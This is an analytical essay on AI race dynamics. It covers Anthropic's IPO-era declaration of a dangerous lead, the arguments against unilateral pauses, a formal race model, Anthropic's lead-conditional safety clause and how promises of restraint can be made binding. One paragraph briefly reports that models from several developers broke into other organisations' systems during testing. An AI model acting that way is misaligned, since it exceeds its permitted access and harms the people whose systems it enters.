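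Tegmark was one of more than 80 people who signed a wider statement against Anthropic that week. The company did not immediately comment, according to UA.News' *More than 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic’s IPO*. Constantin (2026), in *Not a safe AI company*, notes that the signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners but also Beff Jezos, a leading voice of a movement that wants AI to advance faster. The signatories evidently agree that Anthropic's warnings serve its interests, even though they disagree about whether AI is dangerous. Some have interests of their own, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival developer xAI.

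Amodei has answered this kind of criticism twice, though not in direct reply to Tegmark. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In his October reply to Calvin, which Zvi reprinted, he wrote that holding back the Mythos-class models had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's filters against biological misuse block so much legitimate research that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies controlled from China.

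Some of these costs are better evidence than others. Holding back Mythos delayed revenue, but it also let Anthropic tell the world that it had a model too powerful for general release, which would help a company that used danger as marketing. The refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies may win favour in Washington. The biology filters are the most convincing example, because they annoy paying customers every day and do nothing to make the models look more powerful. They suggest that Anthropic's leaders take biological weapons seriously, but are little evidence of whether those leaders would admit to a dangerous lead. Zvi accepts that Anthropic paid real costs, but thinks that other legitimate considerations left it little choice in several cases.

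Amodei's account of the "race to the top" complicates the argument that a company's sacrifices show its sincerity. He writes that candidates often join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. If responsible behaviour attracts staff and customers, the company recovers some of what it gives up. That encourages responsible behaviour, but it also makes the behaviour weaker evidence of sincerity.

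### Rules that would burden rivals

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. In the November essay, Amodei proposed federal legislation for companies at the frontier, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that such regulation would let companies with armies of lawyers write the rules and shut out everyone else. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can pay for government testing and long waits much more easily than a challenger trying to reach the frontier.

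The proposal would not affect a small start-up like Argil unless it reached the frontier. It could hurt Anthropic more than its rivals. A developer improving at double speed would lose twice as much progress in a ninety-day wait as one improving at the ordinary rate. Yet a shared slowdown would protect the leader from being overtaken, which may be worth more to it than the lost progress. Rivals could catch up if only models that advance the frontier had to wait, but developers would be more likely to keep their current positions if the wait applied to every large model. Amodei has not published the text of a bill, so there is no way to tell which version he has in mind.

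The stronger evidence for the objection is a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported on in October. Under the bill, as Tech Trenches describes it, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure and outside evaluation. Anthropic soon said it would revise the part about state laws, and in November Amodei called for federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. The change may have been a sincere response to criticism, but the earlier draft is a reason to judge a company's call for regulation by the bill it supports.

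A waiting period could be worthwhile even if Anthropic profits from it. But claiming a dangerous lead would be useful to Anthropic whether or not the claim was true.

### What OpenAI and Google have at stake

OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion in a private funding round in November and plans to list in 2027, The Standard reports. It has no daily share price yet, but it will soon need to convince public investors that it is ahead, as Anthropic did in October. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes a fortnight in June, before either company had listed, when both published calls for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed to go public.

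OpenAI has a stronger reason than Anthropic to stay silent about self-improvement, because it had pledged to pause development at its top threshold. But it gives up little by warning about danger in general. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people and asked every frontier developer to commit to them. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI gave no number, date or means of enforcement.

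Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so a declaration by Google DeepMind would help Alphabet's share price less than Anthropic's declaration helped Anthropic's prospects, and it could do more harm. A US court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, so Google has little reason to announce that it is also dangerously far ahead in AI. According to Freedom Bunker, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", but he was not making a declaration under Google's framework. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

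Google also owns shares in Anthropic, a competitor, and sells it computing power. Google therefore profits from Anthropic's lead as well as its own, and would not be a neutral judge of either.

### What a bluffer would not pay

A developer's declaration that its lead is dangerous is informative if the developer would not make it unless it were true. Suppose a developer with an ordinary lead could add $65 billion to its value by convincing investors that the lead was dangerous. It would accept a delay that cost $8 billion to do so, but not one that cost $100 billion. A developer worth $1.3 trillion that believed its lead carried a 10% chance of ruin would accept even the $100 billion delay, because its expected loss from carrying on would be $130 billion.

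By this standard, OpenAI's call for limits is weak evidence, since a company that was bluffing could have made the same call without giving anything up. Anthropic's training delay is somewhat stronger evidence, but Anthropic kept selling its existing products, and outsiders could not check the original start date. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. This could cost it more, because customers can't buy a model that Anthropic has already paid to train, and the cost grows the longer the pause lasts.

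A company can also show that it isn't bluffing, with less sacrifice, by letting outsiders measure its progress. An honest developer gives up some confidentiality by doing this, whereas a bluffer risks exposure. Anthropic invited METR to study its acceleration, although according to Tech Trenches it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's study is still much harder to explain as hype than anything Amodei wrote, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from exaggerating its lead over rivals.

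The strength of a declaration as evidence also depends on what it triggers. If declaring a dangerous lead would force a pause, the company usually benefits from staying silent, so "met" is strong evidence and "not met" is weak. If a declaration triggers little and the company is raising money or lobbying for new rules, it is more likely to benefit from declaring. "Met" is then weaker evidence than "not met", because a company that denies having a dangerous lead gives up a chance to impress investors.

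Anthropic moved from the first situation towards the second in 2026. It dropped the pause in February, and by 10 November it had changed its registration document from "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold to "has met", according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The listing was nine days away. A false statement in such a document can lead to lawsuits, which is a reason to take the change seriously. METR had published its findings five days earlier, so Anthropic may have been responding to them. But the timing would equally have suited a company that wanted to impress investors, so METR's measurement is better evidence of the acceleration than Anthropic's own declaration.

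## The argument that a developer should stop only when it is ahead

A developer that concludes its own AI is becoming dangerous could stop training new models until it has dealt with the danger. Developers often reply that if only one company stopped, the world could become less safe. That may be true of a company in a close race, but it is much less convincing for one that is far ahead. Anthropic's safety framework now treats the two cases differently.

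### The case against stopping alone

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect that February, the company describes a collective action problem: everyone might be safer if all developers held back, but one developer achieves little by holding back alone. The argument has five steps:

1. The total risk from AI depends on what all developers do.
2. If one developer stops, others will overtake it.
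3. Those others will be less careful.
4. A developer at the front can do safety research and influence the rules, and it loses this ability if it falls behind.
5. A developer that stops alone therefore raises the total risk.

Anthropic did not claim that this had already happened, only that it looked likely enough to prepare for.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 and later worked on Anthropic's. He has defended the change at length. He thinks some companies close behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and that the pause would make Anthropic look alarmist while helping its rivals recruit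 and raise money. He doesn't rule out that a unilateral pause could be right in future, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

Dario Amodei's objection is broader, because it applies even if every American company stopped. In his November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He also denies that his "race to the top" means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

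Other developers hold similar views. Semafor reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, have suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Google DeepMind's framework treats some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they would do much less good if only one developer adopted them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Outsiders can at least see when another developer releases a system.

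### How well the premises hold up

The fact that total risk depends on every developer is not by itself a reason for one of them to continue. Suppose four developers each have a separate 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 7.8%. If one stops and the others don't change, the total falls to 5.9%. Stopping increases the total risk only if it also raises the risk from each of the other three above about 2.7%. If the developer that stops was unusually careful, with only a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, that threshold drops to about 2.2%, so the argument for continuing is stronger for a developer that really is careful.

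This argument is weakest when the danger is a destabilizing lead. Any developer might release a model that helps somebody build a biological weapon, so one company's withdrawal leaves much of that risk in place. But if one company is so far ahead that nobody can check it, the danger comes from that company and shrinks as others catch up.

Whether others would overtake a developer that stops depends on how far behind they are. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei estimates that the gap between American AI companies is rarely longer than a few months, and Chinese models rarely trail them by more than six to twelve months. If he is right, an American developer that stopped for a year would very probably lose first place.

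But developers that follow closely also depend on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow the United States so closely. They can train on the outputs of American models, copy efficiency gains American companies have already proven, and read about promising techniques. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

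The same article points out that each step up in capability takes several times more computing power, so a developer that gives up a large share of its computers falls behind less than one might expect. In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, computing power and algorithmic efficiency together bring a ninefold gain. At that rate, losing half its computing power would set a developer back less than four months, though it would also leave less for experiments.

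These estimates concern the United States as a whole. They are less reassuring for one American company, because its American rivals have far better access to chips than Chinese developers do and probably depend less on following it. But a single company cannot eliminate the whole American lead by stopping. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of OpenAI, which is six months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If Anthropic stops and OpenAI continues, the American lead shrinks from nine months to six, with OpenAI in front. Amodei's concern about authoritarian states is a good objection to a national pause, but a much weaker one to a pause by Anthropic alone.

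The incidents of 2026 give mixed evidence on whether OpenAI, or whichever company takes over, would be less careful. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins to other organisations' systems by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Anthropic announced its three cases after reviewing 141,000 test runs, whereas Google disclosed its three after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. This suggests that the companies differ more in how readily they report problems than in whether they have them.

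Every developer also has a motive to believe it is the most careful. The students in Babcock and colleagues' experiment formed self-serving views of a lawsuit within an hour or so of being assigned a side, and AI executives have been on their companies' side for years. If five developers all continue because each believes it is the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. A company that speeds up to stay ahead of a careless rival may have to drop some of the precautions that made it the better choice.

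The claim that a developer must be in the lead to do safety work is partly right, because researchers need access to strong models. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 were too weak to reveal much about deception or loss of control, while current ones are an almost endless "gold mine of insight". But a company two or three months behind still has models strong enough to study, and it could keep studying them during a pause in training.

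Influence over the rules is harder to assess. Karnofsky argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, since nobody can accuse it of proposing one because it is losing. That is a good point, but it supports leading only if the leader eventually makes the proposal and accepts the terms. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the "race to the top" still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. He also admits that a leader speeds up the whole field, a drawback the five-step argument leaves out.

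Some critics reject the conclusion even if a pause would mean losing the lead. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

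Lifland and Karnofsky disagree mainly about whether other people would take a pause as a credible signal of danger, as Lifland expects, or mostly dismiss it, as Karnofsky does. There is little evidence either way, because no frontier developer has tried a long pause on its own. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on superintelligence a few hours after Anthropic announced its six-week delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in September that the company was already discussing a slower pace, so the delay may not have influenced the proposal.

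Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The case for continuing relies on this belief, because it matters much less which company is in front if even a careful developer is likely to fail.

### What changes when the developer leads

Suppose a developer is ten months ahead of every rival and stops for four months. If its rivals continue at their usual pace, it is still six months ahead when it resumes. No less careful company has taken its place, and it has kept its influence and its access to the strongest models. The only remaining argument against stopping is that the total risk depends on every developer, but this one has reduced its own share.

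A developer that accepts the argument against stopping unilaterally should also accept that it ought to slow down when it has a comfortable lead. It could still object that a pause costs money or delays medical benefits, but it could no longer claim that the pause would make AI more dangerous.

How long a developer can pause and stay ahead depends on how long its rivals would take to reach its current level. Each month of pausing uses up a month of that time, even if the developer had been improving twice as fast as everyone else. A faster developer gives up more progress by stopping, but its rivals still need as much time to reach the point where it stopped.

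In an early 2025 interview described in Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, Amodei proposed that the United States use export controls on chips to stay two years ahead of China, and spend part of those two years on safeguards. If the two countries were level, he said, neither could risk slowing down. The same reasoning applies to companies.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this reasoning mathematically. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

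A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. Everyone receives 0 if there is a disaster. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can win only by choosing a level below s − d, so its expected payoff from winning is just under s − d. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The rival has no reason to lower its safety level to win if s(1 − e) is at least s − d, which is true when s ≤ d/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to d/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least e.

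With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5 (0.3/0.6), which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. The rival would expect a payoff of 0.2 whether it lost or narrowly won, so it would gain nothing by reducing safety to win. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6 instead, the rival could win with a level just below 0.3. Its expected payoff would then be nearly 0.3, compared with 0.24 for losing, so it would take the risk and win with a much more dangerous AI.

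| Lead | Enmity | Highest safety level the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

The percentages illustrate how strongly safety can depend on the lead, though they are not forecasts. They also show that a developer with the same lead can take more safety precautions if losing matters less to its rivals.

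Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, better information can each increase the danger. If a team knows exactly how far behind it is, it also knows how much safety it would have to give up to win. Publishing accurate measurements of who is ahead could therefore make a race more dangerous, although outsiders need the same measurements to hold the leader to a promise.

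In the model, the leading team gains nothing from being further ahead than it needs to be to win, so it has every reason to use its whole lead to make its AI safer. A real company earns money from its lead every month and may prefer to keep it. The model also counts a safe victory as a success for the winning team, however large the victory. A bigger lead is always safer in the model, whereas acceleration thresholds exist partly because a company could be too far ahead even if its AI works as intended.

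### The lead-conditional clause

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's framework has included a promise that applies when the company leads, listed in Appendix A among several commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) sets two conditions. Anthropic must have or be about to develop a highly capable model, and it must have "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". If both conditions are met, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

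"Highly capable" means the model crosses the threshold for automated research. Since Anthropic declared that threshold met in November 2026, whether the clause applies has depended mainly on its competitors.

The policy does not define a significant lead or specify how many months count as "soon". If the nearest rival were three months behind, the wording would allow Anthropic to argue either that the rival would soon have a comparable model, so the clause would not apply, or that three months is a long time in AI, so the clause would apply.

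The two halves of the clause also set different standards of proof. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead, but it can stop delaying as soon as it no longer believes that its lead is significant. Uncertainty about rivals therefore weighs against both starting a delay and continuing one. The original idea for such policies, which Karnofsky developed with METR, instead made pausing the default for a developer that lacked the necessary protections. The developer could continue if less careful rivals were close behind, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its progress was no longer safe.

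A delay uses up the developer's lead, so the promise can also end before the safety work is finished. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead and needs eight months to show that the risk is contained. After three or four months, it may no longer consider its lead significant and could resume training with half the work undone. Because the clause protects Anthropic from falling behind, it commits the company only to using spare time on safety, not to reaching a particular level of safety.

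The size of the risk is as open to judgement as the size of the lead. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and says it means the term in its plain sense. A dangerous concentration of power seems to qualify. But the clause sets no probability threshold for the risk and no test for whether an argument is strong. Anthropic itself warns that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment.

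The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make both judgements, because they have the final say on Risk Reports and development plans. Dave Karpf, an academic who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, objects to leaving such decisions to the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race whose speed he proposed to regulate, and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, and his objection does not depend on doubting it.

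Anthropic faces one useful check if it concludes that the risk across the industry is high but continues partly because rivals would cause much of it anyway. Its Risk Report must then describe what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards. If the reasoning about rivals plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic therefore can't justify continuing just by saying that its rivals are close behind, unless it also maintains that the overall risk is low.

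A second commitment in the appendix applies when every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay if necessary. Neither commitment covers the most common situation, a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover.

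### How hard it is to measure a lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. First place on the index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay there was about seven weeks. A six-week delay would have lasted for most of a typical stay in first place.

How long a model stays in first place doesn't measure how far ahead it is, so short stays do not establish that nobody has a significant lead for long. A model can take first place by a margin too small to matter, or be far ahead and lose first place a month later when a rival releases a model it had been preparing all year. Rankings also depend on when developers release their models. Suppose one developer finishes a model in January and releases it in June, while its rival finishes an equally good model in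 April and releases it at once. The public sees the rival in front for two months, even though it finished three months later.

Anthropic's Mythos-class models are a real case of this kind. Anthropic partly gave up its lead by holding them back, and Amodei says that lead was several months long, which is longer than a developer typically stays at the top of Epoch's index. He could be exaggerating, but internal leads could also easily be longer than public ones, since developers use their best models themselves before selling them.

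Karnofsky acknowledges that it is very difficult for Anthropic to know the state of competitors' safeguards, and often their capabilities too, particularly when a model is still in training or used only internally. He considers this a reason to avoid strict commitments based on competitors. It is also a reason to doubt that "clear evidence" of a lead will ever be available. Because any rival may have a secret model, a developer could be far ahead for months without having to admit it.

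Amodei's estimate that American companies are "rarely" more than a few months apart is more useful than the index for judging the clause, because he can take his own company's unreleased models into account, though he can only guess at those of other companies. If he is right, the clause will rarely apply, and Anthropic would have to recognise an unusual situation on poor evidence to apply it at all.

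### Why a lead is hard to spend

A small lead does not give a developer enough time. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By his figures, no American company is that far ahead of the others, nor is the United States that far ahead of China. A developer that was three months ahead and stopped for three months would get between an eighth and a quarter of the time he wants, and would then be level with its rivals. Lifland thinks even two years would be far too little.

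A developer with a large lead would have enough time to stop, but also much more to lose by stopping. A company two years ahead could charge high prices, attract the best researchers and use its models to move further ahead. If its leaders believe the world is safer while they are in front, they will also see a large lead as their best chance to do good. They could always find a reason to put off stopping, for instance that they will need the time more when the next model arrives.

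A developer can therefore oppose stopping at every stage without contradicting itself. While its lead is short, it can say that stopping would let somebody worse win the race, and once its lead is long, that the advantage is too important to waste. These positions are compatible only if the developer would be willing to stop at some lead in between, and no developer has said how long that lead would have to be.

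Developers can resist this tendency. If Amodei's account is right, holding back the Mythos-class models for four months used up part of a lead. A developer can also use its lead a little at a time. Amodei described the six-week delay in November as substantial because the gaps between companies are so small. But the arithmetic doesn't require a company to use its lead as the lead grows, and the company has both financial and mission-related reasons to keep it.

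A fixed rule would reduce the conflict of interest. A company could promise, for example, to use half of any lead beyond four months for safety work. With a ten-month lead, it would spend three months on safety and still be seven months ahead. It might misjudge its lead or bias the estimate in its own favour, but it could no longer decide afresh each time whether to use its lead for safety work.

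### What a developer could do about a dangerous lead

Several of the possible responses would leave the lead as large as before.

| Response | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|
| Hold back releases but continue training | Unchanged or larger inside the company |
| Delay training | Shrinks by about a month per month, if rivals continue |
| Share safety methods | Unchanged |
| Share models or research methods with rivals | Shrinks or disappears |
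| Slow down together with rivals | Roughly unchanged in capability, longer in time |
| Agree on a maximum capability for everyone | Shrinks as rivals approach the maximum |
| Accept joint control | Unchanged, but the company no longer controls it alone |

Elon Musk, who leads the rival developer xAI, supported Amodei's call in September but favoured the mildest response. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do nothing about a destabilizing lead. It could make one worse, because rivals would have less to learn from and governments would know less about the company's capabilities.

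Delaying training reduces the lead if the company really slows down. UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to security, monitoring and similar tasks during its delay, and was moving more than 100 other employees. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for some of the lost time.

Amodei prefers a slowdown that all the leading companies share. He wrote in September that it would give them time for safety work without their losing "commercial advantage" or the United States losing its lead. This makes it attractive to a leader, and it would help with dangers that come from rushing. But if two companies both halve their speed, the one behind needs twice as long to reach the other's current level. Governments would have more time to respond, but the imbalance between the companies, which is the other reason a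 lead is destabilizing, would remain. Amodei also notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

A limit on capability, such as the flexible one that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November, would be less favorable to the leading company, which would reach it first and have to wait while the others caught up. How much the company would give up depends on where the limit is. A limit far above today's models would leave it plenty of room to pull ahead.

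Sharing the models themselves would end a lead fastest, but it would also put dangerous capabilities into more hands, possibly those of the careless developers in the original argument. Joint control avoids this. Several companies, or a company and a government, would have to agree before anyone used the most capable models for certain purposes. The lead could remain, but the power that came with it would be divided. This would most directly address the fear that one company could act unchecked, though the partners might abuse their power together. None of Anthropic's competitor commitments requires it to share its models or accept joint control. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building human-level AI first, and to assist it, but that promise applies when OpenAI is behind.

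## Promises of restraint and what makes them binding

A developer that is level with its rivals gives up little by promising to slow down if it ever gets too far ahead. By the time the promise applies, the developer has a valuable lead, and the people who decide whether to slow down are those who would lose by it. A precommitment is an arrangement someone makes in advance so that they would lose something by breaking a promise later, or be unable to break it.

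### Why people bind themselves

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he later begs them to let him go. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment. People usually prefer more options, as he notes in *Ulysses Revisited*, so anyone who gives some up needs a special reason. Ulysses's reason is that he expects the song to ruin his judgement for a while.

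Tying Ulysses to the mast would have been useless if his crew had obeyed his later orders to release him. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, quotes Spinoza, who compared the crew to judges whose king has told them to disregard even his own commands if those break the established law. The king binds himself by allowing others to refuse him.

The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc likes to ask his students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust, since both of them give orders. *Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc, 2026) takes its title and this question from the tradition of Ulysses and the Sirens. The earlier Ulysses has warned the crew about the later one, and everybody knows what the Sirens do. A company's change of mind is harder to judge. Executives who loosen a promise after taking the lead may have given in to the money and power that come with it, or they may have learned that the promise was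 a mistake. In either case, they will probably believe that they have learned something.

A promise can also fail when nobody's judgement has changed. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never pay for dams there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best policy, and people who foresee this build there anyway. The government ends up with both the houses and the dams, even though it made the best choice available at every step. When the two economists shared the Nobel Prize, the prize committee (2004) described this as a problem of time consistency, in which the best plan today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

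An AI developer that promises to pause at a dangerous level of capability has a similar problem. The promise reassures regulators, attracts cautious employees and may persuade rivals to do the same. By the time the developer reaches that level, it has already had most of these benefits, while nearly all the losses from pausing are still to come. Rivals who expect it to carry on have little reason to hold back themselves. The executives need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen, as Kydland and Prescott said of policymakers.

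In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) shows how people can make a position credible. He imagines a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than that. At $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so the seller can believe him when he refuses. But the seller could offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet, and the buyer would then be free to pay more.

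A developer's promise to its own board or shareholders is weak because they may be as keen as the executives to cancel it. Schelling points out that the legal "right" to be sued helps companies, since without it nobody could rely on their contracts. AI developers have given hardly anyone outside the company similar power to hold them to a pause.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk carries no penalty for the speaker, whether or not it is true. The Georgetown research centre CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if they fail to follow through. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for a government to send one. It can sink costs by doing something that is expensive whatever happens next, such as mobilising troops, or it can tie its hands by making a public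 threat or commitment, which hurts it only if it backs down in front of its own citizens.

Anthropic made a sacrifice by delaying for six weeks, but that does not oblige the company to delay again. A promise of restraint concerns what a developer will do later, so to make it binding, the developer has to make breaking it difficult or damaging to itself.

The political scientist Kai Quek has added two more kinds of signal. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes installment costs, which the sender pays bit by bit, and reducible costs, which it can partly recover later. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds could make a sender more credible when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low. A developer could apply this by depositing several billion dollars with an independent body, which would return the money if the developer kept its promise. We can't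 learn from an experiment how rival AI companies would react, but a deposit would at least give the developer a financial reason to keep its word.

### When breaking a promise pays

If a developer's leaders care only about the company's value, they will keep a promise only if breaking it would cost the company more than keeping it. Suppose a developer with a lead worth $20 billion promises to pause for six months if AI speeds up its research dangerously. If its rivals slow down too, the pause would cost it 30% of the lead's value, or $6 billion. Breaking the promise would cost it $10 billion in lost customers, recruits and goodwill, so it would keep the promise.

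Three years later, the lead is worth ten times as much, or $200 billion. The pause would now cost $60 billion and breaking the promise would still cost $10 billion, so the developer gains $50 billion by breaking it.

The promise stopped being credible when the lead passed about $33 billion. If the lead grew at a steady rate, that happened only eight months after the developer made the promise. Outsiders who relied on it during the other 28 months had no credible assurance, and the lead became large enough to worry about during those months.

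A company might lose more by breaking a promise as it grows, because it has more customers who could leave. But a long lead also makes customers more dependent, because they would have to accept a worse model to punish the company. Leaders may also keep a promise at a loss because they think it is right. This would make the promise more reliable, but leaders who believe their lead makes the world safer could feel morally obliged to break the promise.

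The table below starts from the original promise and changes the assumptions.

| Change | Cost of keeping the promise | Expected cost of breaking it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 billion | $10 billion | Kept |
| Outsiders notice only half of all breaches | $6 billion | $5 billion | Broken |
| The developer can rewrite the promise first, which avoids 80% of the damage | $6 billion | $2 billion | Broken |
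| Rivals carry on, so the pause costs twice as much | $12 billion | $10 billion | Broken |
| The lead grows tenfold | $60 billion | $10 billion | Broken |
| The lead grows tenfold, but somebody can also collect a penalty of 30% of its value | $60 billion | $70 billion | Kept |

These cases suggest five tests for a promise of restraint:

1. Outsiders can observe the event that triggers it.
2. The developer cannot amend it alone.
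3. Breaking it has a real cost, which grows with the value of the lead.
4. Somebody outside the company's control is entitled to enforce it.
5. It still holds if rivals do not make or keep similar promises.

A case from the 1950s illustrates the first test. Schelling describes how the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But the agency had not settled how much each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone. Anthropic's acceleration threshold has the same difficulty, because it compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI had contributed little. Schelling advises attaching a promise to something visible, even if it isn't exactly what matters. Employers pay salespeople for sales because they can't measure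 effort. A developer could similarly tie its promise to the computing power used for a training run, or to the date a new model starts work on its successor.

For the second test, Kydland and Prescott suggest rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and a two-year delay before changes take effect. Anthropic put five versions of its safety framework into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. With a two-year delay, none of them would have applied by November. Some of the changes made the framework stricter, so a sensible delay would cover only changes that loosen it. Someone would then have to decide which changes loosen it. Anthropic described its April rewording of the acceleration threshold as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but the new wording ruled out the reading that would have been easier to meet.

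Anthropic's lead-conditional clause does well on the fifth test because it applies only when rivals are behind, but it fails the first test because outsiders can't see how far behind the rivals are.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

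The promise remains in the Charter, but OpenAI has never announced that a rival has met the conditions. OpenAI's executives would have to decide that a fierce competitor was both careful and likely to succeed. If they preferred to keep competing, they could simply estimate the competitor's chance of success at 45%. OpenAI wrote the Charter itself, and no outsider has a clear right to enforce the clause, so ignoring it would mainly damage OpenAI's reputation.

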